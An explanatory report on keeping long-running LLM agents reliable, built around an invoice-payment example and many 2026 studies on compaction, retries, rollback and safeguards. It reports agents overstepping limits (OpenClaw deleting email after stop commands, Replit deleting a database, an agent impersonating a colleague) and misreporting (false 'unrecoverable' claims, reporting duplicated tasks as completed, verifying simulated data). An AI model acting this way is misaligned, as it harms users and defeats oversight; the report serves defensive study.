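| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Each cell shows the share of 15 sessions in which the agent broke the rule. GLM seemed safe in the main test mostly because it wrote good summaries. A company that tests only the model doing the work could miss a problem with the model that writes the summaries.

Compaction increased violations most for rules that apply only within one company. Violations rose by an average of 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A model is no more likely to guess the invoice company's €10,000 limit than the $100 one.

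The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. In tests with three models, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, instructions that the harness kept out of the summary. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory note. The accountant therefore needs to know whether her harness summarizes the saved instruction. Chen also had the harness copy the rule back in after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

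Agents should break fewer rules in ordinary runs than in these tests, because every test session ended with a request for the forbidden action and the summaries were deliberately short. Chen found that 88% of summaries kept the rule with a 300-word limit, but only 23% did with a 15-word limit. Chen and colleagues cite the study in their survey of long tasks and note that a summary focused on the task can easily omit a rule that comes up only when an agent breaks it.

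Repeated summaries may make the loss more likely. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative example, without measurements, of a warning never to call the production database directly that survives the first summary but disappears by the third. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents can also lose track of their progress. The researchers gave agents either the full history or a summary and sampled 24 possible next actions under each. Recent events had a weaker or distorted influence on the agent's decision once they were summarized. An invoice agent that loses track of its progress might prepare a payment twice or stop before the last invoice.

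### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent had begun deleting her email after losing an instruction in this way. The agent, OpenClaw, had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

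Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Yue's explanation of the cause fits Chen's results, but a leftover instruction may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, and Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could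 find but might have missed something.

Yue could learn little about the real inbox from weeks of success on the test inbox if the smaller inbox never triggered compaction. The invoice company could have the same problem in its first unusually busy week. If 40 invoices fit into the agent's context but 70 don't, the accountant could have checked its work for a month without seeing how it behaves after a summary. To find out, she would have to test it on a batch large enough to trigger a summary, using a copy of the accounting system.

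## What should happen after a check finds an error?

Once a check has found an error in a real run, the right response depends on how far the error has spread. The agent can simply discard a wrong amount that exists only in its context. If the amount is already in a payment draft, someone has to delete the draft, and if the bank has sent the money, someone has to get it back. The table starts with the response that changes least:

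| Response | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the request | A passing fault, such as a dropped connection | Any lasting cause, and possibly a second payment |
| Replan | A poor choice of steps | The belief behind the plan, and changes already made |
| Restore a saved state | Later changes to the agent's files and context | Payments, emails and anything else outside the saved state |
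| Compensate with a second action | Much of the effect of an outside action | Delay, fees, and actions that nothing can reverse |
| Hand over to a person | Doubt that the agent cannot resolve | Work that waits for an answer |
| Stop | Further damage from this run | Everything the run has already done |

The examples below assume that the company lets its agent send payments under €3,000 without the accountant.

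### Retrying a payment that may have gone through

A retry is harmless when the agent is only reading. If the connection drops while it searches the supplier list, it can search again. But suppose the agent asks the bank to pay Harlow Print €1,840 and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid without yet showing the payment in its records. If the agent looks up the payment, it will find nothing in all three cases.

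The usual protection is a duplicate key, which engineers call an idempotency key. The sender attaches this label to the request, and the bank stores it. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first result and doesn't pay again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, worked out what each response would do in the three cases. Applied to the invoice, this is how many times Harlow Print would receive its money:

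| Response | Request never arrived | Still in progress | Paid but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait or stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action, using 25,930 simulated runs and nine models. When the service had acted and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was still in progress, the strong models duplicated it in 56% of runs, with rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

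Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. If the first payment request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again to complete the payment. If the request is only delayed past that point, every check the agent can make before resending gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and both payments go through.

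Waiting longer before checking helps, but less than keys do. In one test, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Runs with no duplicate or missing action | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgement | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Duplicate keys available for every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

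The invoice company could wait an hour on a Monday morning, but some slow payments would still go out twice. Automatic retries that the harness made without reporting them to the model reduced the share of correct runs from 72% with no safeguard to 50%.

Keys work only if the service recognizes them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on twelve office workflows, both under normal conditions and when the service acted but its reply was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of trials with a lost reply. Simply resending the request duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. With keys, recovery rose from 65% to 100% on a bank transfer and from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal. But only three of the services recognized keys, so recovery across all twelve workflows rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%,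 a difference that could be due to chance.

### When the model writes the request again

A conventional program can store its request and send an exact copy. A language model usually writes a new one, which can change the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a typical formula:

key = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time interval)

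The hash function turns these items into a short key, and almost any change to them produces a different key. If the agent writes "Invoice 2231, Harlow Print" in the first request and "Harlow Print, inv. 2231" in the second, the bank receives two different keys and treats the requests as separate payments. A retry in the next time interval also gets a new key, even if its contents are identical.

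In Li's tests with keys available for every action, agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent invented a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Another 56 retries followed a first request sent without a key, and 68% of them caused duplicates.

Small differences in wording can also lead a model to choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct one only 10 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the correct key.

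Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies. The invoice company could build the key from the supplier number and the invoice number. If the agent then misread the amount on its second attempt, a service with rules like those of the payment company Stripe would reject the request because it reused the key with a different amount. A service may keep keys for only a limited time. *RetryBench* assumes 24 hours, which would be too short to stop next Monday's run from paying the same invoice again. A weekly task therefore also needs the guardrail rule against paying an invoice number twice.

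### Replanning with the same false belief

Agents rarely repeat a failing request unchanged. In 3,625 runs where *Agent-Diff* (2026) identified a recovery attempt, agents looked up a correct value in 79.8% and repeated the same request in 12.1%. Looking things up and trying another approach works well when the first approach can't work but the agent has understood the task.

Returning a rejected draft to the agent works badly when the error comes from something the agent wrongly believes. Suppose the notes file states that Harlow Print and Harlow Printing Supplies are the same firm. The agent drafts a payment to Harlow Print with the other firm's bank account, and a guardrail returns it because the name and account don't match. If the agent still believes the note, it can change the name to Harlow Printing Supplies. The new draft passes the check, but the money still goes to the wrong firm.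 The harness should remove the note and have the agent read the tax number on the invoice again before it makes another plan.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AquaMend*, studied when to recheck a belief and when to undo the work based on it. Their simulated robot pours water into cups and can be wrong about how full they are. Let q be the probability that the belief is wrong, r the cost of rechecking it and B the cost of undoing the work. Under simplifying assumptions, rechecking first is cheaper than undoing the work immediately if

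r < (1 − q)B

A recheck takes time r and has a probability of 1 − q of showing that the work was right, which saves the time B needed to redo it. Suppose the invoice agent's match is 90% likely to be wrong, rereading the tax number takes one minute, and redoing the affected work takes 30. Rereading saves three minutes on average (10% of 30), which is more than the minute it takes, so the agent should reread the number first. The formula assumes that a recheck always gives a definite answer and that beliefs fail independently. A more general version of the method recovered in 28 of 32 simulated cases that did not meet all these assumptions, and it reduced total losses by 21.6% compared with restarting. Its advantage over an older troubleshooting method was not statistically significant.

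*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that making a new plan does not undo the agent's earlier changes. If the agent has wrongly marked an invoice as paid, later steps may skip that invoice even after the agent recognizes the mistake.

### Restoring a saved state

A harness can save the agent's context and files at each decision and return both to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gave the restored agent a short note about what had gone wrong. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the method raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks. Restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts reached 70.8%.

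The gain was larger on the researchers' own benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks, where they also removed one part of the method at a time:

| Method, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restore the context and files, and add the note | 87.8% |
| The same without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| The same without restoring the context | 65.9% |
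| The same without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but not its files was worse than continuing, because the agent then worked among changes it no longer knew about. Of 50 runs that were already stuck, the full rewinding method rescued only 30%, while continuing rescued 8%. After every submission, a program also reported the first requirement the agents had failed, which is help the invoice agent would lack.

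The harness has to choose how far back to restart the task. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that resuming just before the error made much better use of a fixed number of attempts than starting over. But that point is hard to find, and Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the points their judges chose would have made success less likely. Timing is also difficult. According to *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), rolling back too early can cut off a promising attempt, while waiting too long lets the damage grow. Its method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the same intervention can rescue some runs and disrupt others.

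Repeating work need not use much more energy. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two versions of a rollback to the start of the interrupted turn. For each kind of late tool failure, one version completed 27 of 30 goals and the other completed 29. A harness that always used the more energy-efficient version would use 6.5% more energy per completed goal than one that chose the lowest-energy method for each failure. Always resuming would use 15.2% more and always restarting 18.7% more, even with the best version of each.

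Reports from users are less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products and frameworks. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, with 10 unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes worked fully in one of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider lost his own unsaved work when he undid a bad edit. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, where people rarely write about a recovery that worked, so these figures are not failure rates. Language models did much of the classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

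### Why the payment stays paid

Suppose the agent pays Harlow Print at step 65 and the harness crashes at step 66. The harness restores the state it saved at step 64:

| | Step 64 | After the payment | After restoring step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's context | Payment due | Payment sent | Payment due |
| Agent's notes | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid |
| Bank | Nothing sent | €1,840 sent | €1,840 sent |

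The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends another. If it also writes a new reference number, the bank has no reason to connect the two payments, and Harlow Print receives €3,680 in total.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that recognized duplicates by their reference numbers. They used Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and restored a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test was small and used only one model, but the researchers also found reports of problems with the side effects of tool actions in 12 agent frameworks. Most of these describe actions or whole runs that happened twice.

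The researchers propose a log of irreversible actions that a restore leaves untouched. When the agent requests a payment after a restore, a second model compares the request with the log. If only the reference number has changed, the harness returns the recorded result instead of sending the payment again. They haven't tested this remedy, and the second model could make mistakes. The invoice company could use a simpler version that looks up the supplier number and invoice number in a payment log outside the saved state.

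### The Replit database

Sometimes a saved state exists but the agent says it doesn't. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. The agent also told him the database couldn't be restored. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said the agent had hallucinated that claim and that checkpoints did reverse the deletion.

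The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had started rebuilding the data or had let the backup expire. Replit responded by making the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. This should correct false claims about what the product can do, but documentation cannot show whether a particular database has a usable backup. The invoice company should test its backups by restoring one, and the accountant should know whom to ask when the agent says something is lost.

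### Undoing an outside effect with a second action

A restore cannot recall a payment, so the company needs a second action that reverses the payment's effect, which engineers call compensation. In a method called a saga, every step has a matching action that reverses it, such as a cancellation for a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that database transactions, which keep or reverse a group of changes together, become slow or cause chains of rollbacks during long tasks. It also warns that relying on prompts for compensation exposes the process to the language model's errors.

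*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a reverse action for every outside effect since the last checkpoint. For a payment to Harlow Printing Supplies, that action is a refund request, which Harlow may ignore. Reversing effects also becomes harder when several agents work at once. If the accountant has already deducted the overpayment from Harlow's next invoice, a refund would recover the money twice.

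*Atomix* (2026) combines retries, protection against duplicates and compensation. In a test on 30 customer-service tasks with a 30% fault rate, 57% of the tasks ended correctly with no leftover or duplicate effects. Replaying from a checkpoint reached 53%, one task fewer, and six other methods, including an ordinary saga, reached 0% to 7%. None of the 38 products and frameworks in Hapuarachchi's study offers compensation for the outside effects of an agent's actions, so a company that needs it would have to build it.

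The simplest way to prepare for an error is to record how to reverse a change before making it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical changes should go through a conventional script, which can write an "undo file" with the original values. Such a file would be enough to restore a changed entry in the supplier list, but reversing a bank transfer needs the recipient's cooperation, and an email can't be withdrawn once the supplier has read it.

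### Asking a person

A person can sometimes settle a question the agent cannot, for example by phoning Harlow Print to ask whether the money has arrived. In Li's simulation, agents could ask an operator, who could see what had really happened and answered after 15 minutes. When a service offered no way to look up earlier actions, the strong models asked the operator in 87% of the runs with a fault and duplicated the action in 13%. When the service offered an incomplete record, they duplicated the action in 28% to 31%, because they trusted the record instead of asking.

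A safeguard can also lead to more duplicates. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before every repeated request, it asked the operator in 3% of the runs with a slow request, down from 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the harness's check couldn't detect slow requests either.

Asking for approval before an action works only if someone reads the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, and a few reports involved both problems. The reports suggest that many people stop reviewing requests when there are too many. They can't show how often people approve a request without reading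 it, because they cover only cases in which something went wrong.

A long record of approvals may be poor evidence of how much someone trusts an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. In Hapuarachchi's collection, human approval or interruption led to full recovery in 7 of 22 reports and failed in 9. One user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a deletion command on his home folders.

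More informative approval requests would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. The practitioner study recommends also showing whether the action is reversible. The accountant could judge "Pay €1,840 to Harlow Print's new account; the bank cannot recall this payment" much more easily than a tool name and a supplier number. Fewer requests would also help. She would answer about eight a year if she approved only the first payment after a supplier changed banks, compared with about 2,080 if she approved every payment separately.

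### Staging changes before they take effect

With staging, the agent prepares its changes where they have no outside effect, and someone releases them later. The payment drafts in the original invoice task work this way. Deleting a wrong or duplicate draft does no harm, so the harness can retry or restore without risking a second payment, as long as it also removes the old drafts.

CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, told IT Brew about a similar arrangement. An agent for a cleaning service sometimes risked overwriting good records when employees uploaded forms. Combs added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary area and notifies an employee, who can reverse a change if it looks like a duplicate or an overwrite. He gave no figures on how many errors this catches.

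Unlike approval during the run, staging lets the agent finish the other 39 payments without waiting for an answer, and the reviewer sees the finished result instead of a series of commands. A program can also compare the whole batch with the invoices before anyone looks at it. But the accountant may still release the batch without reading it, as quickly as she would click "approve". She could have the program block the release until it has compared every draft, so she only needs to examine the ones it cannot confirm.

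### Stopping the run and the schedule

If nobody can establish what happened, the agent should stop. In Li's tests with slow requests, agents that never resent the request had duplicates or omissions in 1% of 84 runs. But if Harlow Print's payment request never reached the bank, stopping leaves the invoice unpaid. The harness therefore has to record the payment as uncertain and tell the accountant which payment to check.

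Refusing a single action may not stop the agent. One person in the practitioner study rejected several requests, then saw the agent try another route and didn't know whether it still respected the limit. Only the harness can reliably stop the agent, by ending the run and withdrawing access to the payment tool.

The harness also has to pause the schedule. Otherwise, if the agent stops after 22 of 40 invoices because of the false note about the two Harlow firms, the next run will start on Monday at 8:00 with the same note. Before turning the task back on, the accountant needs to correct the note, finish or reassign the remaining 18 invoices, and check every payment the agent made while the note was in its file against the bank's records.

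## Which safeguards would have caught the failures on record?

A company that can't build every safeguard at once can decide where to start by looking at failed runs and working out what could have caught the mistake in each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does this for 95 runs.

### Where the errors in 95 failed runs began

In all 95 runs, several agents worked as a team. Who&When, a public collection in which teams answer questions that require web searches, files or calculations, supplied 88 of the runs. In 29 of those, an orchestrator (an agent that directs the others) led a fixed team called Magentic-One. In the other 59, a system called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question. The remaining seven runs come from a smaller collection that includes programming work.

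A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as where the error began, whether anything in the record contradicted it and which safeguards could have caught it. No person repeated the work, so nobody knows how often a human annotator would have agreed. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison on 40 runs for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Agreement between their model and human labels was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance, and agreement between the human annotators was 0.61. But their model chose among seven broad types of failure, which is simpler than filling in 38 fields.

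Who&When allows one outside comparison, because its human annotators marked the decisive step of every run, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Without using these labels, Claude put the start of the error at the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier answer may still be consistent with the human label, because a wrong assumption can stay in a plan for several steps before an agent acts on it. Claude came within one step of the human label in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs.

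In 42% of the 95 runs, the error began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Most of the remaining errors came from garbled handoffs between agents, faulty tools or defective instructions. The median error in the Who&When runs began 18% of the way through. In a 200-step invoice run, that would be step 36, with most of the invoices still unprocessed.

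In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these it was there when the error began. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

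An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response removed the error completely. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

### Which safeguards could have reached the errors

Claude listed every kind of safeguard that would have examined the right information and acted on the right part of the system, and named the most direct one for each run. The study doesn't sort these safeguards into guardrails, checks and verified context, so the last column is an interpretation.

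| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 | Continuous checks |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 | Guardrails and continuous checks |
| Fresh check of the environment | 43% | 17 | Verified context and continuous checks |
| Stall rule | 40% | 14 | Continuous checks |
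| Provenance on stored facts | 38% | 20 | Verified context |
| Human review | 33% | 0 | Continuous checks |
| Runtime rules on actions | 32% | 3 | Guardrails |
| Tests | 21% | 8 | Continuous checks |

The table leaves out coordination rules for teams of agents, which could have affected 19% of the runs, and two safeguards that could have affected fewer than 5% each.

A task contract states the required result, the limits on the agent's actions and the evidence it must provide before reporting success. The invoice company's contract could require one draft for every invoice received since the last run and forbid changes to the supplier list. A guardrail would enforce the ban, and a check at the end of each run would count the drafts.

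The shares overlap heavily. Claude listed an average of 3.7 kinds of safeguard per run, and at least 39 runs had failures that an independent judge and a task contract could each have caught. A company that already has one of these would therefore gain less from adding the other than the table suggests.

Provenance was the most direct safeguard for more failures than any other, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected the invented facts. Guardrails on actions rank low partly because agents that answer questions rarely need to do anything forbidden. These guardrails would probably matter more for an agent that sends payments.

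The 74% for judges is the least convincing figure in the table. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, even the best judges located the first mistake in fewer than a third of flawed software and terminal runs. At that rate, a judge would find the mistake in at most about a quarter of these 95 runs, though many were shorter and may have been easier to judge. Claude also recorded 44 runs in which a verification step wrongly approved something. These mistakes began in different ways, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 inventions and six garbled handoffs, so a general instruction to verify the work wouldn't have specified where to look.

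Nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place, so every percentage in the table is a judgement based on the record. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often a safeguard would have interrupted a successful one. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so catching the first would not necessarily have saved the run. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault was often in the plan or the instructions and would have recurred.

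The sample also provides no evidence about harm outside the agents' own workspace. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, and the researchers found no outside consequences in the other three. They describe one such case from a different collection, set in a simulated software company. An agent logged into the company chat as an administrator had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A guardrail could have blocked the new name, a check could have caught the wrong recipient, and a stall rule could have ended the wait.

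Some failures began in the harness. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the work. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. These counts come from a text search of the logs, not from Claude's annotations. A judge that examined only the agents' steps could miss such a fault, but a program that counted the payment drafts on Monday morning would detect any missing because of a crash.

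### Early errors in coding runs

*Failure as a Process* has a larger sample and stronger labels. It covers 1,794 runs on terminal tasks by seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and made the final decisions. Their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old.

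The decisive error again came early. It occurred by step 7 in half of the failed runs, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In 57.9% of failures, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information that would have prevented the error. A lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8%. The most common specific cause, at 30.7%, was an assumption the agent had not checked.

One agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when the version-control program found no repository. Checking the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

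In the median run, only one step separated the agent's decisive error from the point after which the run never recovered. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared around step 16. A check every ten steps would often come too late for the agent to correct itself, but the harness might still be able to restore an earlier state.

Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs. This fits the finding that agents in the 95 runs seldom used the evidence against their errors. Some of the difference may be because the successful runs had easier tasks, where errors are simpler to understand and fix.

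The researchers also tested a live monitor, a model that read the run so far and judged whether it was already beyond recovery. It detected 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For errors in which the agent had neglected a requirement, detection rose from 3% to 22%. This is direct evidence that a written task contract can help a checker. But even the better version missed most failures, and the monitor flagged fewer than 9% before the run was beyond recovery.

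### Testing safeguards one at a time

Running the same tasks with and without a safeguard gives better evidence than judging old logs. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied failed terminal runs and wrote specific rules for the situations that preceded the failures. One rule applies when an agent starts a server and then tries to finish. Because the server would shut down with the agent's session, the harness prompts the agent to restart it independently of that session and test it with a separate command.

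They then compared these rules with three kinds of general advice on the 14 tasks where the rules applied. For 24 of the 28 attempts in each group, a program could also determine whether the agent had taken the right corrective action, such as testing the restarted server.

| What the harness did | Attempts that passed | Right corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 28 | 11 of 24 |
| Applied the specific rules | 17 of 28 | 22 of 24 |
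| Sent a general review message at the same moments | 10 of 28 | 13 of 24 |
| Told the agent to verify its work before finishing | 11 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Asked the agent to reconsider | 12 of 28 | 12 of 24 |

The specific rules raised success by 25 percentage points over the general review message, but with only 14 tasks the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 46 points. Neither a well-timed interruption by itself nor a general request to check the work helped. The researchers, who work for Failproof AI, based the rules on failures from the same benchmark, so the rules may help less on unfamiliar tasks. Still, the invoice company should probably add "Confirm the tax number before paying either Harlow firm" to its harness instead of "Check your work carefully".

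A fresh look at the environment can do harm as well as good. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, gave an agent outdated information during simulated household tasks. From the same point, they let the agent continue once with a new look at its surroundings and once without. The new look rescued some runs and ruined others. The researchers therefore trained a program to estimate the chance of success without a fresh look, p₀, and with one, p₁. It scores the fresh look as

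u = (1 − p₀)p₁ − λp₀(1 − p₁)

The first part raises the score when the run would probably fail without a look. The second lowers it when the run would probably succeed undisturbed, weighted by λ. If p₀ is 0.80 and p₁ is 0.85, then with λ = 1 the score is the difference between them, 0.05, which favours looking. With λ = 2 it falls to −0.07, so it is better to leave the agent alone.

Before interrupting a run, the program also requires signs that the agent has received wrong information and is likely to fail. It raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% of 300 test runs, a gain of nine runs, and never interrupted a run when the agent's information was correct. The test used one small model, Qwen3-14B. The fresh look also added an action and more text to the agent's context. A program that compares bank accounts outside the agent's context avoids this, at least when the numbers match.

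Some safeguards help only when something has gone wrong. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (2026) removed progress checks, along with the recovery steps they trigger, from agents in two simulated environments. On tasks that required recovery from a failure, success fell from 39.2% to 27.7% in one environment and from 65.4% to 21.5% in the other. On routine tasks, the agents did about as well or slightly better without them. An accountant who tried such checks for only a few ordinary weeks might therefore see no benefit.

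Verified rules about how tools behave can matter more than a record of the current state. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) removed the components of a harness one at a time. Removing the store of verified rules about side effects that the tools didn't report did the most damage. For the invoice agent, such a rule might be that changing a supplier's name also cancels its scheduled payments. Removing the record of the current state also hurt, because agents lost track of that state during long workflows.

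### Do different safeguards catch the same errors?

A second safeguard helps only with errors that the first one misses. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) removed components one at a time from a control system for robots and other physical agents. Before an action takes place, one stage checks whether the agent may use the capability and another applies the policy rules. Together they intercepted 97.2% of the actions they should have stopped. The figure fell to 50.9% without the capability check and to 56.7% without the policy rules.

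If no other component intercepted these actions, the two stages overlapped on only about 10% of them (50.9 + 56.7 − 97.2). The system needed both stages because they mostly caught different problems. Neither could replace the component that monitored execution, without which the system detected none of the violations that arose at that stage.

The code and the language-model questions in *Think Before You Act* may overlap a little more. On the airline tasks, their combined gain was about 3 points smaller than the sum of their separate gains, but this could easily be due to chance.

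The share of errors that passes two checks is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose a program misses 20% of wrong payments and a judge misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 6% of wrong payments pass both. But if both rely on the same misread invoice total, the judge might miss 80% of the errors that get past the program, and 16% would pass both. To detect this, the company has to test the judge on wrong payments that the program missed, rather than on a random set of wrong payments.

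*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of this problem in payment approval, Luca Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. At equal safety, the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9%. For the invoice company's 2,080 payments a year, that would be about 154 needless holds compared with 19. Three judges reading the same scan should therefore count as one source, and a purchase order from the accounting system as another.

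*VeriHarness* looks for errors that several attempts share. It uses one investigation to settle disagreements among the attempts and another to challenge the points on which they agree. Only the second can lead to a correction when every attempt contains the same mistake.

Adding information to a checker can make it worse. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds checkers for agent tasks. One part supplies rules that the task doesn't state, one tells the agent what evidence the checker will receive, and one turns this information into verdicts. On customer-service tasks, the full system had an agreement score of 0.787. Without the part that forms verdicts, the score fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 of an ordinary coding agent with none of the three parts. The incomplete system wrote more tests and rejected more correct work. On software repairs, removing the extra rules changed nothing,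 so the benefit of a safeguard depends on what the task leaves unstated.

The company also needs to decide what happens when a program and a judge disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a program's rejection should always override a judge's approval. If the account in a draft differed from the one in the supplier list, the harness would hold the payment even if the judge found the agent's explanation convincing. The judge is still useful for problems that fixed rules can't capture, such as an email in which Harlow Print says that half the order is still on its way. The paper lists three types of failure for which it found no programmed safeguard.
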